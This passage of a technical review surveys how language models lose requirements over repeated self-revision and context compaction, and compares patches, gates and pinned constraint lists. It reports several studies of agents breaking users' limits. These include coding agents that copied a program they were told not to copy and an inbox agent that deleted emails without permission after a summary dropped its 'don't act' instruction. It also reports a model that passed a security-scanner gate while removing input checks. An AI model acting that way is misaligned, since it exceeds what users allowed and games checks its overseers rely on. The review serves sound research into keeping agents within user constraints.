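Patches also let a system accept part of a revision. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) describes splitting a revision into search-and-replace edits that don't overlap, then comparing different subsets of them. If the library's original rewrite had added the date in one edit and the apology in another, the software could have kept the date and dropped the apology.

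Selecting edits this way is harder when they depend on each other. The method first tries each edit alone and discards any that causes an error, so it would discard an edit that works only alongside another. Edits to separate regions of code may also have linked effects, although according to the paper they can't interfere. Software can apply such edits in any order, but one may still make another necessary. For example, Mill Lane's entry and the word "two" are in different parts of the notice, and changing one makes the other wrong.

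*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) allows for linked edits in its method for repairing mathematical descriptions of planning problems. Each repair has a contract similar to RevGuard's. If two places have to change together, the contract permits changes to both. This works if the system has identified the link, which is easier in a set of equations than in a notice.

A patch, like a lock on wording, can't protect properties of the whole answer, such as length or tone. An added sentence can also contradict a later paragraph or repeat something the reader already knows. Catching these problems requires checking the complete answer after the software applies the patch. Patches can also make the repair less likely to succeed, as Cheng and colleagues found with line-numbered patches.

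### A gate protects only what it measures

The main objection to gates is that a revision can pass every check and still lose something that nobody checked. A gate may even make such losses more likely. In the reading passages, deleting a difficult name is an easy way to lower the grade level, so a gate that measured only grade level would favor revisions that delete such names.

Programs that pass their tests can also fail on new inputs. Between 88% and 93% of DiSH runs ended with a solver that succeeded on every sample input, but the finished solvers produced feasible solutions for only 82% to 85% of new inputs. On one problem, the sample inputs had at most nine nodes and the new ones had at least 1,541. The solvers succeeded on 59% to 78% of these larger inputs.

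Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, report that a gate made hidden losses more common. GPT-5-Nano revised 24 short programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, such as adding features or improving performance. A scanner called Semgrep looked for known patterns of insecure code. Claude Opus 4.5 separately reviewed the programs for security losses that a scanner could miss, such as deleted input checks, and its verdicts had no effect on which revisions the gates accepted. The table shows the share of runs that ended with more security problems than they started with:

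| Method | According to the scanner | According to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-refinement | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject if the scanner finds a new problem | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject if a test fails | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject in either case | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full method | 0% | 2.1% |

The rise from 12.5% to 20.8% could easily be chance, since with 96 runs per method it is a rise from 12 runs to 20. Adding a second gate also brought the figure back to 12.5%. The rise is still cited as a warning about gates, including by Agyekum and Santos in their study of infrastructure code. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as a sign of safety and made larger changes, but in their own data the runs with the scanner gate changed slightly fewer lines in total (71,348) than the unprotected runs (71,998).

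The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the scanner gate made the scanner's results perfect without reducing the hidden losses. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing new because the database query still had a safe form.

The full method adds something close to a protection set. Before each revision, software lists "anchors", which include security functions, defensive code and rules that must continue to hold. It then rejects revisions that fail a test, add a problem the scanner can detect, change too many lines or remove an important anchor. Agyekum and Santos propose a similar lock on security checks that the code already passes, but haven't tested one.

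With the full method, only two runs ended with more hidden losses. But the method also lowered the share of tasks the model completed to 77%, from 100% when nothing could reject its work. The model would have completed fewer without explanations of earlier rejections, which raised the success rate of its retries from 23% to 53%.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the anchors only as guidance, with no gate. The scanner detected that 2.5% of these runs got worse, compared with 11.5% of unprotected runs, and the model still completed every task. A gate without anchors reduced the figure to zero, but the model completed only 72% of its tasks. Written protections did well in this test, which is the closest these studies come to comparing them directly with a gate, but the comparison is rough. No whole number of runs out of 96 gives 2.5%, so this test must have used a different number of runs,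 and Chen and colleagues don't report the hidden losses for either version.

### Comparing the methods

The best choice for each requirement depends largely on whether a program can check it. A gate suits the library notice's word limit and date, while a protection set suits its friendly tone. The guarantees below assume that the checks are correct.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it can miss |
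|---|---|---|---|
| Protection set in the prompt | An accurate list of what the draft gets right | Nothing, because the model may not follow it | Anything missing from the list |
| Limits that tighten as tests pass | Tests that measure progress | Nothing, because the limits are instructions | Failures on untested inputs, and improvements that need larger changes |
| Patch | Editable text and software to apply the changes | Text outside the patch stays the same | Overall length, tone, and statements elsewhere that the patch makes false |
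| Strict rule | A consistent check of every protected constraint | No accepted revision breaks a checked constraint | Unchecked losses, and repairs that require a temporary loss |
| Total rule | A consistent check of every counted constraint | The number of met constraints never falls | Unchecked losses, and an important constraint traded for minor ones |
| Keeping the best version | Saved versions and a reliable way to rank them | The final answer scores at least as well as the first draft | Unmeasured losses, and rounds spent on damaged versions |

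## Keeping requirements in view over many rounds

Checks and protection sets work only while the system keeps track of what the user asked for. By the tenth round, nine drafts and nine sets of criticism may lie between the library's request and the text the model is revising. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the software usually has a model summarise it and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a requirement, the model no longer has access to it unless the user repeats it or it is stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

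The many-round formula assumes that the corruption rate γ stays constant, so it is too optimistic if γ rises as requirements fade from view.

### Requirements spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, school mathematics and summarising documents. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models.

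When the models received all the pieces together in one message, they scored about 95% as well as they did with the original instruction, so splitting the text did little harm by itself. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when an instruction came in just two pieces.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on those answers after the user supplied the missing details. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Long answers made these problems worse, probably because they mixed the model's assumptions with the user's requirements.

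In self-refinement the model usually has the whole request from the start, so the 39% doesn't carry over directly. A smaller test is more relevant, because it measured how much repeating the requirements helps. It used four of the tasks:

| How the user gave the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
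| One per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message restates everything that the models in the first row received, yet the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. The earlier conversation was still in the context window and seems to have kept influencing the answer. Repeating the requirements is still worthwhile, and ContextGuard also solved more tasks with its reminder than without it. But repetition doesn't cancel the effect of old drafts. Deleting those drafts may not help either, since Jiang and colleagues found that removing earlier dialogue didn't reliably improve final success.

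### Damage without a long conversation

Repeated editing can damage a document even if each edit starts in a fresh session. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. They wrote a program for each of 52 fields to compare the result with the original, and ran ten pairs of edits in a row.

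After these 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6's scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4's scored 71.5. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits.

Every session included the full instruction and the current document, so forgotten instructions can't explain the loss. But the model never saw the original document again. If one edit dropped an expense from the ledger, the model received a ledger without it in the next session and couldn't tell that anything was missing.

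About 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss came from sudden drops, in which a pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points, and 45% of its runs had no such drop. Comparing each new version with the last good one could therefore catch much of the damage, if a program can make the comparison.

Scores after the first few edits poorly predicted later scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. These edits reorganise whole documents, which is much harder than adding a date to a notice. Results also depended heavily on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Newer models probably do better overall, because the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

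With gentler editing, a text can stop changing instead of getting worse each round. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 polished 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. Every prompt repeated the same eight rules, which included preserving all claims and numbers and leaving a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be. With the model set to minimise randomness, the first round changed about 6% of the text on average and the last changed 0.03%. GPT-5.5 eventually returned every abstract unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged ten of the abstracts, found the meaning intact in all ten, and preferred the final version each time.

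Repeating the rules and explicitly permitting the model to change nothing may each have helped, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The text could also have become stable while still containing errors, because the prompt included the paper's title and the current abstract but not the original one. If the first round had dropped a number, the rule about preserving numbers couldn't have protected it in the second round, since it was no longer in the text. The judge found no such loss, but it evaluated only ten abstracts, and no human expert checked them.

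### When the revision prompt names only one goal

The polishing prompt covered what to keep as well as what to improve. An influential earlier method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), covered only improvement. Anthropic used it to make training data through repeated self-revision. A model trained to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. All 16 concerned harm.

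Separate models, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scored every version. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell, but a score that combined the two rose.

The fall in helpfulness isn't necessarily a regression in the sense used for the library notice. A refusal is less helpful to someone who wants to break into a wifi network, but refusing was the purpose of the revision. The scores don't separate this intended loss from the loss of harmless advice that the answer could have kept. The paper also warns that such scores become less reliable at higher values. Still, the result is what one would expect if a revision prompt named one quality and omitted a competing one.

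Anthropic dealt with this outside the revision loop. To keep the new model as helpful as possible, the researchers also trained it on the helpful model's unrevised answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

### What summaries leave out

A model that summarises its own notes can lose most of them in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on how to carry out tasks in a set of simulated apps and rewrote them all after each task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

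Their remedy was to have the model write only new entries instead of rewriting the notes. Ordinary software adds these entries to a list and merges near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. In a test on the same apps, the average score was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 when the model rewrote the notes in full, and 70.3 when it made small additions, so most of the benefit of keeping notes depended on not rewriting them.

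Those notes held lessons about how to do the tasks, so losing them lowered the score, but losing a user's rule may not affect the score. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had to recreate an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message. Whenever the conversation reached a set length, the agent summarised it and continued from the summary.

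Although the prompt for the summary included an explicit request for any constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that had been left out could rarely return. The models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries leaving out an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. This difference may explain part of the rise over time, if the runs with the most summaries came mainly from the models that dropped more rules.

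Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a summary:

| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but those files are unlikely to record that the user wanted the login page left alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which does not include prohibitions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a more basic difficulty is that the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

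Forgotten rules don't explain every violation. In the program-copying test, the cheating began before the first summary, when the rules were still in the context. The link is clearer in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which reports no violations when the shortened context kept the user's limits and an 87% violation rate when it left them out.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the full conversation in a file as a safeguard and included the file's location in the summary, but task scores didn't improve. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to search such a file if it doesn't know what the summary left out.

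### Pinning the user's conditions

A safer approach is to keep the user's conditions out of the summary and attach them to it afterwards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, first showed why this might be necessary. An agent was told to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, and given the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the conversation was long enough to need a summary. After the summary and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions.

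Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user's next message restated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. That is a large improvement, but most offices would still find 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions unacceptable. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so an agent given the restated rule would still have a wrong task description that conflicts with it.

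Wang and colleagues then inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and tested several ways of shortening the conversations. On average, the shortened conversations kept only 17% of the constraints. This is far below the 81% in Salle and colleagues' real coding sessions, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues built many of their test conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, so an early constraint may have looked like part of a finished task. With constraints from real software projects, the best method still kept only 28.6%.

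Their solution uses a small language model that reads the user's messages but not the agent's. The model adds each constraint it finds to a separate list, which the software attaches to each summary. The lists held between 90% and 95% of the constraints. To measure compliance, the researchers asked the main model to choose between two responses, one of which broke a constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to guessing, and between 93% and 96% of the time with the list.

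### Maintaining a protection set

ContextGuard builds its protection set for a single revision, so the set never has to be updated. Over many rounds, the set would need a fixed part, which records the user's requirements word for word, and a part that changes. Paraphrasing can weaken a requirement until it is lost, as when "at most 100 words" becomes "keep it short" and then disappears. Park comes close to keeping such a fixed part by extracting the constraints from the user's instruction before the first draft and evaluating the answer against them in each round.

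The changing part is the model's judgement of whether the current draft meets each requirement. If both parts are in one list, the model's "confirmed" entries can look like instructions from the user. Suppose the library's request says the Hill Road branch will be open from 10 to 4 on the day of the closure, but the draft says 10 to 6. The model misreads the request and marks the draft's hours as confirmed. The table compares what can happen next if the system carries that entry forward with what can happen if it checks the draft against the library's request each time.

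| Round | Confirmed entry carried forward | Draft re-checked each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model wrongly confirms "10 to 6" | The model wrongly confirms "10 to 6" |
| 2 | The critic questions the hours, but the protection set forbids changing them | The check finds that "10 to 6" doesn't match the request, and the model corrects it |
| 3 | A summary replaces the conversation and keeps only "Hill Road hours confirmed: 10 to 6" | The software attaches the library's original words to the summary, and the hours pass the check |
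| 4 | Even a perfect critic can't find the mistake, because the correct hours are gone | The hours pass again |

In the middle column, the system's only record of the facts is now a misreading from the first round. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with their growing notes. When an agent labelling financial documents had no correct answers to learn from, its notes lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

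Re-checking gives the system more chances to notice a mistake. If each check independently had a 40% chance of passing the wrong hours, three checks in a row would all pass them about 6% of the time (0.4³). The real figure would be higher, because a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again. Using a different model for some checks could help, as could requiring each verdict to quote both the request and the draft.

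Each extra check is also another chance for a false alarm, so programs should do the checking where they can. When a requirement that programs can't check fails after passing several times, the system could require a second opinion before moving it from the protection set to the fix set.

Software should also update the list one item at a time, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, so that the model never has an opportunity to rewrite it whole. And it needs a way to retire items. Wang and colleagues treat a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, or until it no longer applies. Suppose the library later moves the closure to 16 March and drops the word limit. The record might then look like this:

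| The library's words | Status | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The library will be closed on 9 March" | Replaced by a later message | No longer checked |
| "Sorry, we're closing on 16 March instead" | In force | Not met, because the notice still says 9 March |
| "No more than 100 words" | Withdrawn by a later message | No longer checked |
| "Hill Road is open from 10 to 4 that day" | In doubt | The library needs to confirm the hours for the new date |

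If the old date stayed in the protection set, the model would have instructions both to change it and to keep it. The last row is harder, because the library never mentioned Hill Road when it moved the closure. A system that links related items could ask about the hours.

Only a message from the user should be able to retire a requirement, not a summary that omits it or a draft that breaks it. The system also has to be cautious about what it takes as permission. In the inbox experiment, the user's message after the summary was only a prompt to carry on, and a system that treated "continue" as approval would have retired the one instruction that protected the emails.
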